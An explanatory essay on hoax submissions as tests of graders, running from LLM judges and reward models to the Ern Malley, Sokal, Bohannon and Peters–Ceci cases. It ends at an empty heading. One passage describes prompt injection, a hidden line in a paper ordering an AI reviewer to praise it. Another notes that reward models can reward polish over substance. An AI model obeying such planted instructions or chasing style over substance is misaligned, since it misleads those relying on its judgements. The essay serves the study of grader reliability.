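# Testing AI graders with hoax submissions, from Ern Malley to reward models

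## What is a hoax submission, and what is an AI grader?

A hoax submission is work that its author knows is worthless but sends to a grader as if it were sincere, to test the grader. A grader here means any person or system that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects work, such as a magazine editor, an examiner, a conference reviewer or a computer program. Because the author already knows the work is worthless, the verdict is evidence about the grader. In the best-known literary case, the Ern Malley hoax, two Australian poets wrote deliberately bad verse in 1943, and the editor of a modernist magazine published it with high praise.

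Many graders are now AI systems, and the same test works on them. It is also much easier to run, because nobody has to keep up a false identity for months and a tester can send a thousand fake submissions in an afternoon.

### Four kinds of fake

Hollow text is fluent and well presented but has little or no substance. For example, an essay on the causes of the First World War might include the sentence "The conflict arose from a complex interplay of forces whose significance still shapes our understanding of the era," which names no cause. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, complained of the same quality in AI-written reviews of scientific papers, calling it "low information density."

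A fabricated result is an intelligible claim based on invented data. An example is "In our trial of 412 nurses, a ten-minute walk before each night shift cut medication errors by 31%", when no trial took place.

A planted error is a known mistake that the tester inserts into otherwise genuine work. In a real clinical paper, one altered line might read "60 of the 80 patients recovered, a rate of 85%". (The rate is 75%.)

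Gibberish is a string that no human reader would take for language, such as "vrrk olt pemmqa 88 zzu ilb ilb tk".

These fakes test different abilities. A careful reader can spot hollow text from the page alone by noticing that a sentence, such as the one about the war, asserts nothing. Invented data are much harder to catch, because the nurses' trial could have happened and an honest report of it would look the same. A reviewer can ask for the raw data or search for a trial registration, but often can't tell from reading alone whether the data are real. An editor who prints hollow text has therefore read it badly, but even one who reads well may trust the author and print a competent fabrication.

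Some planted errors are harder to catch than others. Anyone can check the recovery rate by mental arithmetic, but a false line about what an earlier experiment found will get past every reader who does not know the experiment. Planted errors are useful because the tester knows exactly where the fault is and can see whether the grader found it or only complained about something else. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) planted errors in published papers to measure which flaws an AI reviewer would catch.

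Gibberish is worth sending to a scoring program, though not to a human editor, because the program will return a number for almost any string of characters unless its designers have added a check.

Prompt injection, in which a paper contains a hidden line of text ordering an AI reviewer to praise it, is different from a hoax submission. It exploits the way the software handles instructions, and the rest of the paper may be perfectly good. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes this trick, which most conferences forbid.

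### Large language models as judges

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Developers adjust the numbers using an enormous body of text until the predictions are good, then train the model further to follow instructions.

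*Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for England's exam regulator Ofqual, contrasts such general-purpose models with older marking programs, which developers built and trained for one task at a time. In some of the older programs, an expert could trace every mark back to a feature of the essay. Nobody, including the designers, can straightforwardly do this with an LLM. Williamson also holds that LLMs lack true semantic understanding. This claim is disputed, but a hoax test does not depend on it, because the tester controls the submission and observes the mark it receives.

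An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to score or compare pieces of work. According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), the prompt typically contains the original question, one or more answers, the criteria, and sometimes a reference answer to compare against. The judge may score one answer, choose the better of two, or rank a longer list.

The prompts are short and ordinary. One in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tells the model it is an expert evaluator and asks for a whole-number score from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, with no explanation. A textbook version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a scale of 1 to 10 and asks for step-by-step reasoning before the score. To compare two answers, the prompt labels them A and B and asks which is better, sometimes allowing a tie.

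*RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes choices between two answers as central to collecting preferences for training, whereas school marking and other grading against a rubric need a score that is meaningful by itself. In either format, the output can change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers and the randomness in the model's text generation. The same essay may get different marks if it is submitted twice, so a single verdict on a single fake is weak evidence.

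### Reward models

A reward model gives an answer a single score. Developers train it on preference data, then use its scores to train another model. They usually do this as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant.

The process begins with people, who read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers collect many such choices and fit the reward model to them, so that the answer people preferred gets the higher score. In the standard formulation, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

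P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only the gaps between scores, the scores have no natural zero, and a reward of 3.1 is meaningful only in comparison with the rewards for other answers to the same request.

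The reward model then scores the assistant's answers in place of people. The training procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely, typically with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. This repeats many thousands of times, and no person needs to read the answers.

Nobody writes a rubric for a reward model of this kind. *JudgeStealer* points out that the model's criteria come from its training data and that it usually gives no explanation with its score. If the people who made the original choices leaned towards longer or more confident answers, the model may reward length and confidence even if nobody intended it to. An editor who falls for a hoax prints one bad issue, but a reward model that scores polish too highly can do so throughout training, and the assistant will learn to supply more of it.

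### Where AI graders are in use

Automated marking in schools has moved well past trials, usually with people checking part of the work. *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* describes the system that the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) has used since 2025 to help mark a national writing assessment. NZQA says the system marked over 55,000 pieces of writing in May 2025, and that human markers checked more than a third of them, those near the pass boundary. In Texas, an automated engine gives the first score to written answers in the state tests, and the Texas Education Agency also sends at least 25% of them to human scorers. No More Marking, a British company, reports in *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) that it has assessed nearly half a million pieces of student writing, mostly from England, using both human and AI judgement. Tushara (2026), in *New AI tool helps teachers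 mark geography essays*, reported that Singapore's Education Ministry has a tool called Markly that helps teachers mark and comment on geography essays, with English, history and social studies to follow.

Ofqual, England's exams regulator, does not allow AI to be the only means of deciding a student's mark in public examinations. Its *Using AI in marking* (2026) does call AI promising for checking human marking and for training markers.

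Scientific peer review has both official and unofficial AI graders. The official case is the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), where each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review. Biswas and colleagues, who built the system, report that it generated all the reviews in less than a day for under a dollar a paper. It reviewed each paper in stages, using a code interpreter to test the mathematics and web search to find earlier literature. The reviews included no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer, so strictly speaking the system advised the graders. AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference, and people still make every decision.

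The unofficial case is the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. In November 2025 Emi ran detection software on the reviews and classed 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. Over half showed some AI involvement. Unlike AAAI's, these reviews included ratings, which went to the people deciding which papers to accept.

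The 21% figure is uncertain, and it comes from a detector sold by Emi's company, Pangram. Pangram sensibly checked the detector on reviews from 2022 and found that it mistook no human review for a fully AI-generated one. But Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, compared it with their own detector on reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's detector classified 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, and theirs classified 5%. Most of the disagreement is over reviews that a person may have drafted and an LLM then polished. Nobody knows the true labels, but the lower figure may well be too low, because in tests the newer detector missed about a third of AI-written reviews from models outside its training set. Even 5% of the 75,800 reviews that Baumann and colleagues count for the conference would be nearly 3,800.

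Conferences have different rules on how reviewers may use LLMs. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose any LLM use and holds them responsible for what they post. It uses detection software only to select cases for people to examine. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning let authors choose whether their reviewers could use LLMs to understand papers and polish reviews. According to Baumann and colleagues, it then rejected 497 papers after finding that about 1% of all reviews broke a no-LLM rule the reviewers had agreed to.

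AI developers use LLM judges heavily. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and a simple script can mark it if each task has one right answer. Summaries and conversations have no answer key, and *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) describes LLMs increasingly replacing costly human annotators for such work. LLM judges are also used in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers tasks that have no automatic check, where an LLM judge supplies the score, in one set-up just an integer from 0 to 9. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists learning from AI feedback among the main uses of judges that choose between two answers. In this kind of training, the judge's choices replace the human choices used in RLHF.

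### Style against substance

Substance is whatever the grader is supposed to reward, such as a true claim, a valid argument or a real result. Style is anything about the presentation that can change without changing the substance, such as vocabulary, tone, length and formatting.

A tester has to know what a grader is for before calling a high mark for an empty essay a failure. *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) sets out New Zealand's marking scheme, which has four elements worth up to 4 points each. Content covers "what is said rather than how it is said". The other elements are Language, Structure and Accuracy, and Accuracy here means grammar, spelling and punctuation, not truth. Most of the 16 points therefore reward the writing itself, which is reasonable in a writing test. Williamson notes that research on automated essay scoring mostly concerns short pieces,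 of about 300 words, that the software scores for quality of writing and not for content. A graceful but empty essay deserves some marks on a test like that, though it deserves none on a history question.

In everyday work, students who know more also tend to write better, so a grader could reward only polish and still agree with human markers much of the time. This is one reason why agreement with human marks cannot settle what a grader is rewarding. Williamson reports that research and industry guidance both treat such agreement as insufficient by itself. The judge prompts quoted earlier add to the difficulty because they combine accuracy and clarity in one number, so a score of 82 out of 100 does not show how much came from each.

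A hoax submission deliberately mismatches style and substance to test which one determines the score. For example, a tester might compare two answers to the same request, one correct and plainly worded, the other polished but empty. With an LLM judge, the tester checks which answer gets the higher mark, or which one the judge picks. With a reward model, the tester subtracts the empty answer's score from the correct answer's and checks whether the difference is positive or negative.

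## What did the Ern Malley hoax show about the editor who was fooled?

In 1943, James McAuley and Harold Stewart were poets in their mid-twenties working in an army research unit at Victoria Barracks in Melbourne. They had gone to the same Sydney high school. Both had tried modernism, a movement that broke with traditional forms and often with plain sense, and had come to despise it. They particularly disliked the dense, dreamlike verse of Dylan Thomas and his followers. The main Australian outlet for such work was *Angry Penguins*, a small magazine co-edited by Max Harris, a 22-year-old student in Adelaide. Harris was confident, and his own publishing firm advertised his novel by comparing him with Rilke and Kafka.

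### The invented poet

McAuley and Stewart later described their method in a statement to a Sydney newspaper. They opened books at random, including a dictionary, a Shakespeare and a dictionary of quotations, picked out words and phrases, and combined them into "nonsensical sentences". They misquoted, made false allusions and took awkward rhymes from a rhyming dictionary. According to the London Review of Books' review of Michael Heyward's 1993 history, *The Ern Malley Affair*, they also made up a quotation from Lenin, "The emotions are not skilled workers". They copied the first three lines of the poem "Culture as Exhibit", which begins "Swamps, marshes, borrow-pits and other / Areas of stagnant water", from an American report on draining mosquito breeding grounds.

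The hoaxers also had rules, which Isolated Nation's *Bibliophilia Obscura* quotes. The poems must have no coherent theme, only confused hints of a meaning "held out as a bait to the reader". The hoaxers would take no care over technique, except to make it cruder now and then. They would imitate the style of the whole fashion rather than that of Harris in particular.

Then they invented an author, and they said his life took them longer than his works. Ern Malley was a mechanic and insurance salesman who told nobody that he wrote, and he died of Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder, at 25. His sister Ethel found the poems among his things and wrote to Harris for an opinion, saying, "I am not a literary person myself". According to *The Hoaxers*, a web page sympathetic to Harris, Stewart typed the poems with deliberate errors and corrections, and the pair aged the paper with sun and dust.

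Accounts differ on how many poems there were. Harris counts sixteen in his introduction to them, reprinted as *Ern Malley*. The London Review of Books counts sixteen typed poems and an unfinished fragment called "So Long", so totals of seventeen probably include the fragment. Brooks, in *Ern Malley's 'Petit Testament'*, counts eighteen, perhaps by also counting the paired "Sonnets for the Novachord" separately.

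The hoaxers claimed to have written everything in one afternoon, though most reviewers of Heyward's book say it took an afternoon and evening. Buchan's *Supplying a needed poet* puts the output at 424 lines. McAuley remembered starting "about lunchtime", according to the Sydney Review of Books' *Oracles and the Intellect* (2017). If the two worked from noon until ten at night, they averaged a line every 85 seconds, which is fast but possible for practised poets who are copying phrases out of books. *Ern Malley Poet or Hoax?* (1944), a New Zealand Listener article, found the story hard to believe because of the rhyme schemes. The story rests almost entirely on the hoaxers' word, and it is untrue of at least one poem, which McAuley had written earlier.

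### Publication, exposure and trial

Ethel's first letter included only two poems, as Lamey recounts in *The art of the hoax*. Harris wrote to his co-editor, John Reed, about a "terrific discovery" and asked Ethel for the remaining poems and everything she could tell him about her brother. The Autumn 1944 issue of *Angry Penguins*, which came out in June, gave Malley about 30 of its 108 pages and a cover by the painter Sidney Nolan. The magazine called Malley one of "the two giants" of contemporary Australian poetry.

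Doubts began almost at once. Brian Elliott, a lecturer who had taught Harris at Adelaide University, decided that Harris had written the poems. Elliott reviewed them in the student paper with a parody in Malley's style, in which the first letters of the lines spelled MAX HARRIS HOAX. Harris hired a private detective to watch Ethel's address in Sydney, as Wertheim (2009) recounts in *The Fall and Rise of Ernest Lalor Malley*. A young reporter who had overheard McAuley and Stewart discussing the plan saw the issue and told a colleague. On 25 June the supplement of a Sydney Sunday paper published the hoaxers' names and their statement. This was earlier than the hoaxers wanted, because they had hoped the magazine would first reach Britain and fool Herbert Read, a leading critic and champion of the poetry they disliked.

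The police then prosecuted Harris over thirteen passages in the issue, seven of them Malley's. The main prosecution witness, a detective, testified that he did not know what "incestuous" meant but thought there was a suggestion of indecency about it. The magistrate agreed that the passages were indecent and fined Harris £5 plus costs, which the London Review of Books gives as £21 11s and Wertheim as £2 11s. The scandal increased sales. Harris told the court that the previous issue had sold about 450 copies, while the Malley issue had sold all 900 apart from complimentary and overseas copies.

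Harris's trial matters here because the prosecutor made him explain under oath how he read the poems. Jacket2's *Court Transcript of the Trial of Max Harris* (2005) records his answers. The conviction doesn't show whether he had judged the poems well, because the charge was indecency.

### The hoaxers' argument

McAuley and Stewart described the hoax in their statement as an experiment. They believed that admirers of this poetry could no longer recognise absurdity, but conceded that they might have missed something in it themselves. So they wanted to learn whether the people who wrote and praised it could tell real poetry from "consciously and deliberately concocted nonsense". If Harris had rejected the poems, they wrote, "the tables would have been turned".

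This reasoning depends on three premises: the poems were worthless, Harris accepted them based on the text alone, and his judgement was typical of the people who admired such verse. If all three are true, the admirers could not tell good work from bad.

The hoaxers published their promise to accept defeat only after they had won, which makes it less generous than it sounds. The London Review of Books reports that they had conceived Malley as "a wonderful jape" and put together the high-minded defence when the press asked them to explain themselves. If Harris had rejected the poems, they could have kept the hoax secret. A rejection would also have been weak evidence of good judgement, since editors turn work down for many reasons. A joke can still be a good test, though, if its premises hold.

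### Did Harris judge only the text?

Harris told the court that the first two poems excited him before he knew "anything of it biographically". That can't be quite right, because they came with a letter from Ethel saying that the poet had recently died after months of illness. The story certainly affected him later. He printed the letter in full in his introduction, and afterwards recalled imagining Malley as someone "without the protection against the world that comes from living in it".

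The hoaxers spent more time on Malley's biography than on his poems, and it helped them. Because Malley was supposedly dead, Harris could not ask him what a line meant. Harris was also a young Australian poet who felt cut off from Europe, and Malley seemed to be another, dead at the same age as Keats. But nobody can say how much the biography mattered, because no editor received the poems without it. It could even have exposed the hoax. In *Sidney Nolan interviewed by Michael Heyward, London, 5 April 1991*, Nolan, one of the magazine's editors, recalled decades later that when he first read the typescript, he thought its author must have been to Europe. He said this seemed curious because, according to his sister, Malley had never gone abroad.

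The cross-examination gives the hoaxers better support. The prosecutor took Harris line by line through "Egyptian Register", which Harris considered the most difficult of the poems, and asked what "resinous" meant. Harris did not know and guessed that it referred to "residence". He admitted that he had not looked it up, partly from laziness and partly because he had not thought it necessary. The word still gave him an image of "exoticism", and he had admired it without knowing what it meant, much as the detective had condemned "incestuous". He connected "Tartarian" with the Tartars, then conceded that it might come from Tartarus, the underworld of Greek myth. McAuley and Stewart had set out to offer hints of meaning to a reader who would supply the rest, and Harris did so.

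In fairness to Harris, he was defending himself against a charge of indecency and had every reason to produce elaborate, innocent readings. His testimony may not show how he had read the poems the year before. But the prosecutor also put it to him that nothing would shake his faith in them as literature, and he seems to have agreed. (The typist recorded only the word "No".)

### Can one editor stand for a movement?

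Harris shared the decision with the three other members of the *Angry Penguins* committee, Reed, his wife Sunday, and Nolan, who were also impressed by the poems. Harry Roskolenko, an American officer and poet, included Malley in an anthology of Australian verse published in New York. But all of these people got the poems through Harris or his magazine, and most of them were close friends, so their opinions were hardly independent of his.

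McAuley himself did not regard Harris as a fair sample. He thought fooling the editors of such a small magazine was "taking lollies from children", and the person he most wanted to fool was Read. A successful hoax reveals less about other people when its target is easy to fool.

Read's response is the best evidence that the hoaxers had a point about people beyond Adelaide. He had learned about the hoax from the British press before he read the poems, yet he cabled Harris that he too "would have been deceived". He may have said this out of kindness to a young editor in trouble, and because he already knew about the hoax, the hoaxers could no longer test whether the poems would fool him.

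Some readers were unimpressed by Malley's poems before the hoax was exposed. Elliott had no inside information and thought them ridiculous enough to parody. SA Memory, the State Library of South Australia's history site, records that others found them derivative and of little literary value. J. I. M. Stewart, a British literary scholar in Adelaide, told Harris that they were derivative, though Buchan does not say when. So Harris could have judged the poems more coolly from the text alone. But these readers don't refute the hoaxers' larger claim, which was about devotees of the fashion, because there is no sign that any of them was one. To test that claim, the hoaxers would have had to try several modernist editors who were not in touch with each other.

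### Were the poems worthless?

McAuley and Stewart declared Malley's writings "utterly devoid of literary merit as poetry". Their evidence was that they had written them badly on purpose.

The opening poem, "Dürer: Innsbruck, 1495", does not fit this account. Its speaker pictures a town of painted roofs reflected in still water, discovers that Albrecht Dürer had already painted the same scene, and concludes that he is only repeating other people's visions. The theme is coherent because McAuley had written the poem in earnest, though he later decided it was a failure and reworked it for Malley. According to Wertheim, he called it a "come-on". Buchan says it was also the first Malley poem Harris read, so Harris's excitement began with a serious poem by a talented poet.

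The sonnet that the New Zealand Listener reprinted in 1944 is awkward for the hoaxers too. It opens "Rise from the wrist, o kestrel / Mind" and compares the mind to a hunting hawk, which flies high and risks a fall. Its fourteen lines rhyme *abba cddc efef gg*. A rhyming dictionary makes rhymes easy to find, but fitting them to the pattern while sustaining the comparison takes some care. Other poems are closer to what the hoaxers promised. In "Sybilline" a rabbit's foot "Has worn a haemorrhage in the lining" of the speaker's pocket, and the Listener readily believed that someone wrote this in a few minutes.

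Several critics soon argued that McAuley and Stewart had written better than they intended. The Listener's *Poets in Spite of Themselves?*, from April 1945, collects their opinions. A. R. Chisholm, a professor of French at Melbourne University, found recurring themes and elaborate schemes of ideas in the poems. He compared their author to a highly educated man trying to talk Cockney, whose training keeps showing through. Read considered them "very uneven, often obscure, and sometimes absurd" but still poetic, and argued that nobody can convincingly fake a work of imagination without using imagination. Even Elliott, the first to call the poems a hoax in public, had by then come to admire them, and thought the hoaxers had been blind to "the brilliance of their own execution". Recognising a fake is evidently a different skill from judging how good it is.

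Malley's reputation later spread to the United States. The American poets John Ashbery and Kenneth Koch printed two of the poems in their magazine *Locus Solus* in 1961 and taught Malley to their students. Koch wrote that he found it hard not to agree with Harris's judgement of the poetry. Ashbery had discovered Malley while studying at Harvard, and in *John Ashbery in conversation with John Tranter*, a 1988 radio interview, he said he wished there were more of Malley's books around. Tranter, an Australian poet, later co-edited a Penguin anthology of modern Australian poetry that included the entire sequence. In his introduction to Heyward's book, the critic Robert Hughes saw some truth in the idea that parody had led the hoaxers to real inspiration, but he did not think this could be argued for every poem and called some of them "partly or wholly gibberish".

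These admirers are distinguished, but they all knew the poems were a hoax. The London Review of Books suggests that part of the pleasure is admiring poems that their makers disowned. Ashbery and Koch were also experimental poets, so they were about as likely as any readers to enjoy these poems. Ashbery joked that he had perhaps already written some sequels to Malley.

Ashbery once tried something closer to a blind test. On the final exam for his poetry-writing course at Brooklyn College, he gave students two unsigned poems, one by Malley and the other usually from *Mercian Hymns*, by the respected English poet Geoffrey Hill. He told them that one was a hoax intended to ridicule modern poetry and asked them to say which, with reasons. By his recollection, they were right about half the time, no better than if they had guessed.

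Ashbery's test was better designed than the original hoax in one respect, since the students saw genuine work alongside the fake. It is still weak evidence. Ashbery was recalling the result without giving a count, and a small class can split evenly by luck. If ten students out of twenty choose correctly, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. He also asked which poem was the hoax, not which was better. If students can't tell Malley from Hill, Malley may be good, Hill may be hard to distinguish from nonsense, or the students may be poor readers of both. Wertheim concludes from the affair that nobody can categorically separate the real from the fake in experimental writing, but McAuley and Stewart could have agreed and counted that against experimental writing.

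The hoaxers also had serious supporters. H. M. Green, a Sydney librarian and critic, argued that their detailed account of how they worked ruled out the idea that they had composed great poetry by accident. The account doesn't rule that out, because a careless method can still produce a good line, especially when poets are choosing phrases from Shakespeare.

McAuley made a better argument in 1960, when he distinguished genuine inspiration, in which the intellect shapes what the unconscious produces, from a "pseudo-inspiration" that surrenders to it. On this view, a line that comes from opening a dictionary at random is bad poetry however striking it sounds, because no mind has shaped it into a meaning. Harris held the opposite view and told the court that he judged poems by the result, not by the writer's intention. The hoax could not settle which of them was right about what a poetry editor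 should reward, because it counts as a test of Harris only if McAuley's view is correct.

Harris may well have been right that the manuscript contained good work, but he showed little sign of knowing which parts were good. He printed everything, including the mosquito report, and hailed the author as a giant. Roskolenko, who defended the poems, thought five of the sixteen were excellent. Alister Kershaw, who had laughed at Harris in 1944, later wrote in the Australian Book Review that Malley's work was genuine poetry after all, but that Harris may have overestimated its merit.

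### Why the maker's intention is not enough

McAuley and Stewart assumed the Malley poems were bad because they had tried to write bad poems. That kind of inference is safe for some fakes, because the flaw can be checked without knowing what the tester intended. Anyone can check a planted error in arithmetic, like the false recovery rate in the clinical paper, and a physicist could check some of the statements about physics in Alan Sokal's 1996 hoax article. There is no such check for a poem. The closest McAuley and Stewart could have come was to show the poems, mixed with sincere ones and without names, to several readers whom both sides respected, and to send Harris only those that nearly all the readers thought bad. The readers might not have agreed that "Dürer: Innsbruck, 1495" was bad.

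The same problem comes up when a tester writes an essay meant to be empty to test a grader. A tester who knows the causes of the First World War may mention the alliance system out of habit, and a grader that gives a mark for it has not made an error. The tester needs other people who know the subject to confirm that the essay is empty before counting that mark as an error.

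## What did Sokal and later journal hoaxes add?

The Malley hoaxers could not prove that their poems were bad. Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, avoided this problem by filling his fake article with mistakes that a science student could check. In 1996 the cultural-studies journal *Social Text* published it in a special issue on the "Science Wars", a dispute between scientists and scholars who study science as a social activity. The article claimed that quantum gravity, a speculative theory of space and time at the smallest scales, has progressive political implications. Three weeks later Sokal revealed the hoax in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, published in the magazine *Lingua Franca*.

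Other testers have since used software to write fakes and sent versions of one fake to hundreds of journals. Two psychologists had already tried the reverse in 1982 by sending journals disguised good work.

### Sokal's checkable nonsense

Sokal had presented the "morphogenetic field", a New Age idea, as a cutting-edge theory of quantum gravity, though even its inventor does not claim it is one. He had written that π, the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, now turns out to be a product of history and not a constant. He had also compared feminists who settle for legal equality and being "pro-choice" with mathematicians who settle for the axioms of equality and choice. The axiom of choice has nothing to do with abortion. The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel explained in *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), Lingua Franca's collection of letters about the hoax, that the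 axiom concerns collections of sets with no members in common and states that some further set contains exactly one member from each.

Readers don't have to share Sokal's taste to see that these are errors. In *Sokal's Hoax*, the physicist Steven Weinberg raised a general doubt about hoaxes. If a union economist sent a conservative magazine arguments against the minimum wage that the economist thought were false, the magazine might still be right to print them, because an argument can be sound even if its author does not believe it. That doubt does not apply to Sokal's claim about π, which is wrong regardless of who believes it.

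Sokal came to claim less for his hoax. When he revealed it, he wrote that it showed "at the very least" that some fashionable parts of the academic left had been getting intellectually lazy. A year later, in *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove*, Sokal (1997) wrote that publication alone proved little. It proved only that the editors of "one rather marginal journal" had neglected their duty by publishing an article on quantum physics that they could not understand, without asking anyone who could. It did not prove that cultural studies was nonsense, or even that its standards were generally lax.

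Sokal thought the content of the article proved more, because its silliest passages were genuine quotations from prominent French and American intellectuals. He had only strung them together and praised them. But he could have exposed the quotations in an ordinary critical essay. He said he didn't write one because his targets ignored outside criticism.

The editors replied that they had never judged the article as scholarship. Ross (1996), one of the two editors, wrote that they had found it "a little hokey" from the start and would have rejected it as outdated if a humanist or social scientist had sent it. It interested them because Sokal was a physicist, and the article documented how a scientist might approach postmodern philosophy. They asked him to cut much of the philosophy and most of the footnotes, and he refused. The article then sat unpublished until they planned an issue it seemed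 to fit. *Social Text* had no outside referees, and Ross compared it to the little magazines of the independent left.

In *Sokal's Reply to Social Text Editorial*, Sokal answered that parts of this chronology did not match his saved correspondence, and that the explanation might be more damning than the mistake. Thirty years later, the other co-editor, Robbins, recalled in *Belittled Magazine* that the article got only four readings, all positive. That is hard to reconcile with Ross's account of editors indulging a curiosity.

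If Ross is right, though, the editors would have turned down the same article from someone else, so Sokal's job title mattered more than what he wrote. He could have checked this by sending the article to a similar journal under the name of an unknown literature lecturer. He did not, and he called his experiment "admittedly uncontrolled".

The literary scholar Stanley Fish objected that all research depends on trusting colleagues, so anyone can exploit that trust. Boghossian and Nagel accepted this for experiments, because a referee usually cannot verify reported data. But Sokal's paper was an argument that reported no data, they replied, and its quality "was fully open to view".

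### Automation and scale

In 2005 three MIT graduate students, Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo, wrote a program called SCIgen that generates computer-science papers. It fills the gaps in sentence templates, such as "Many [experts] agree that without [a technology], [an activity] would be impossible", with random technical terms. It adds graphs, diagrams and references in the same way. The students sent two of its papers to a large conference known for mass-emailing invitations. The conference accepted one as a "non-reviewed" paper because no referee had sent in a report, so the acceptance doesn't show how a reader would have judged it.

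SCIgen's main contribution was generating fake papers at random. A random generator has no talent that could accidentally give a fake merit, as the poets' talent did in 1943, and it can produce a new fake for every test at no cost. Other people soon used SCIgen too, and by 2014 the French computer scientist Cyril Labbé had found more than 120 of its papers in conference proceedings from Springer and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The publishers withdrew them. It is unclear how many were hoaxes and how many came from people who wanted a longer list of publications.

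John Bohannon, a biologist and journalist, ran a much larger test for the magazine *Science* in 2013. He wrote a paper reporting that a molecule from a lichen slows the growth of cancer cells, and used a program to vary the molecule, the lichen and the type of cell. Each version had an invented author at an invented African institution. The results were fabricated, but a referee could also find flaws just by reading the paper. He wrote that larger doses had larger effects, but the graph showed the same effect at every dose. The drug was dissolved in alcohol, which the untreated cells did not receive, so the alcohol might have done the damage.

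Bohannon sent versions to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors. By the time he published his results, 157 had accepted the paper, 98 had rejected it and 49 had made no decision. About 60% of the decisions came with no sign of review. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments on any of the paper's scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

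Bohannon submitted to enough journals to compare groups of them. He chose journals from a directory of reputable open-access journals and from a librarian's list of suspected predatory publishers, which charge authors but provide little or no review. Among the journals that reached a decision, 45% of those from the directory and 82% of those from the list accepted the paper. He could also tell whether referees had missed the flaws or editors had ignored referees who found them.

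But he left out subscription journals, so he could not show that open-access journals were any worse. He also sent no sound version of the paper, which makes the rejections hard to interpret. At most 20 of the 98 rejections came with comments that identified a scientific flaw. The other journals may have noticed the flaws without mentioning them, or they may have rejected the paper because they had no interest in lichens or no confidence in an unknown author.

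### Journals that live on fees

Pascual Diago, a professor of mathematics education at the University of Valencia, tested a journal of the kind on the librarian's list in late 2025, as he recounted in Retraction Watch's *Forget pickles and ice cream*. The *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* had emailed him to invite a paper. He asked ChatGPT for an abstract and then a full article on how mathematics teaching affects childbirth. The article included the claims that explaining curved spaces by way of the pelvis "reduces birth anxiety by 13.7%" and that putting the Fibonacci sequence on labour charts causes "mild cravings for prime numbers". He signed it "Pascual Chiago" and cited scholars with names like Cheatillo and Sneakydez.

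He submitted the article on 3 November. Nine days later the journal sent a review that called it "fairly written and interesting", accepted it with minor changes and asked him to cite unrelated chemistry journals. Diago highlighted some passages at random, changed none of them, added the citations along with some invented ones, and sent the file back within five minutes. The journal gave its final acceptance in under an hour, then sent an invoice for $2,949. He never paid, but the journal published the article.

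The case shows that the journal's claim to review papers is false. It is almost no evidence of whether anyone there can judge a paper, because the journal earns a fee only when it accepts one, and a skilled editor with orders to accept would give the same verdict as a program that never opened the file. If a journal accepts 95% of sound papers and 95% of nonsense, its acceptance of a fake reflects its policy towards everything it receives.

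Other hoaxes on such journals have the same limitation. Skeptoid describes a paper that two computer scientists wrote in 2005 in response to conference spam. The paper was a rude demand to be taken off a mailing list, repeated 772 times. In 2014 an Australian academic sent it to a journal in India, which accepted it. One reader commented under Diago's account that a rejection would have been more newsworthy.

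### Sending journals their own papers

In a study published in 1982, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci tested selective journals by resubmitting articles to the journals that had already published them. They chose twelve articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments, each published 18 to 32 months earlier in a different respected journal. Before sending the articles back, they replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and made small changes to the titles and openings.

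Editors or referees recognised three of the twelve submissions. The other nine went through review, and the journals rejected eight of them. Sixteen of the eighteen referees recommended rejection, often citing serious flaws in method.

This is the reverse of a hoax submission, since the work had already passed the journal's test. It can reveal false positives, where a journal rejects sound work. A test made up entirely of fakes cannot detect these errors, because a journal that rejected everything would still have caught the Sokal, SCIgen and Bohannon hoaxes.

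Chance explains the result about as well as bias against obscure institutions does, though readers have often taken it as proof of bias. The journals rejected roughly 80% of submissions, and if they had treated these nine papers like any others, they would have rejected at least eight of them 44% of the time. The referees may have disagreed with their predecessors, as referees often do. To separate bias from inconsistency, Peters and Ceci would have needed a matching set of papers from invented authors at famous universities.

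There is also some dispute about whether such a bias would be a fault. Levy (2023), in a book on academic hoaxes and peer review, argues that knowing who wrote a paper, or where it appeared, can properly affect how good its argument seems. This is reasonable when a referee has to trust the author, for example that an experiment took place, but the argument does not explain why referees found serious flaws in methods that earlier referees could read just as closely.

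### The Grievance Studies project

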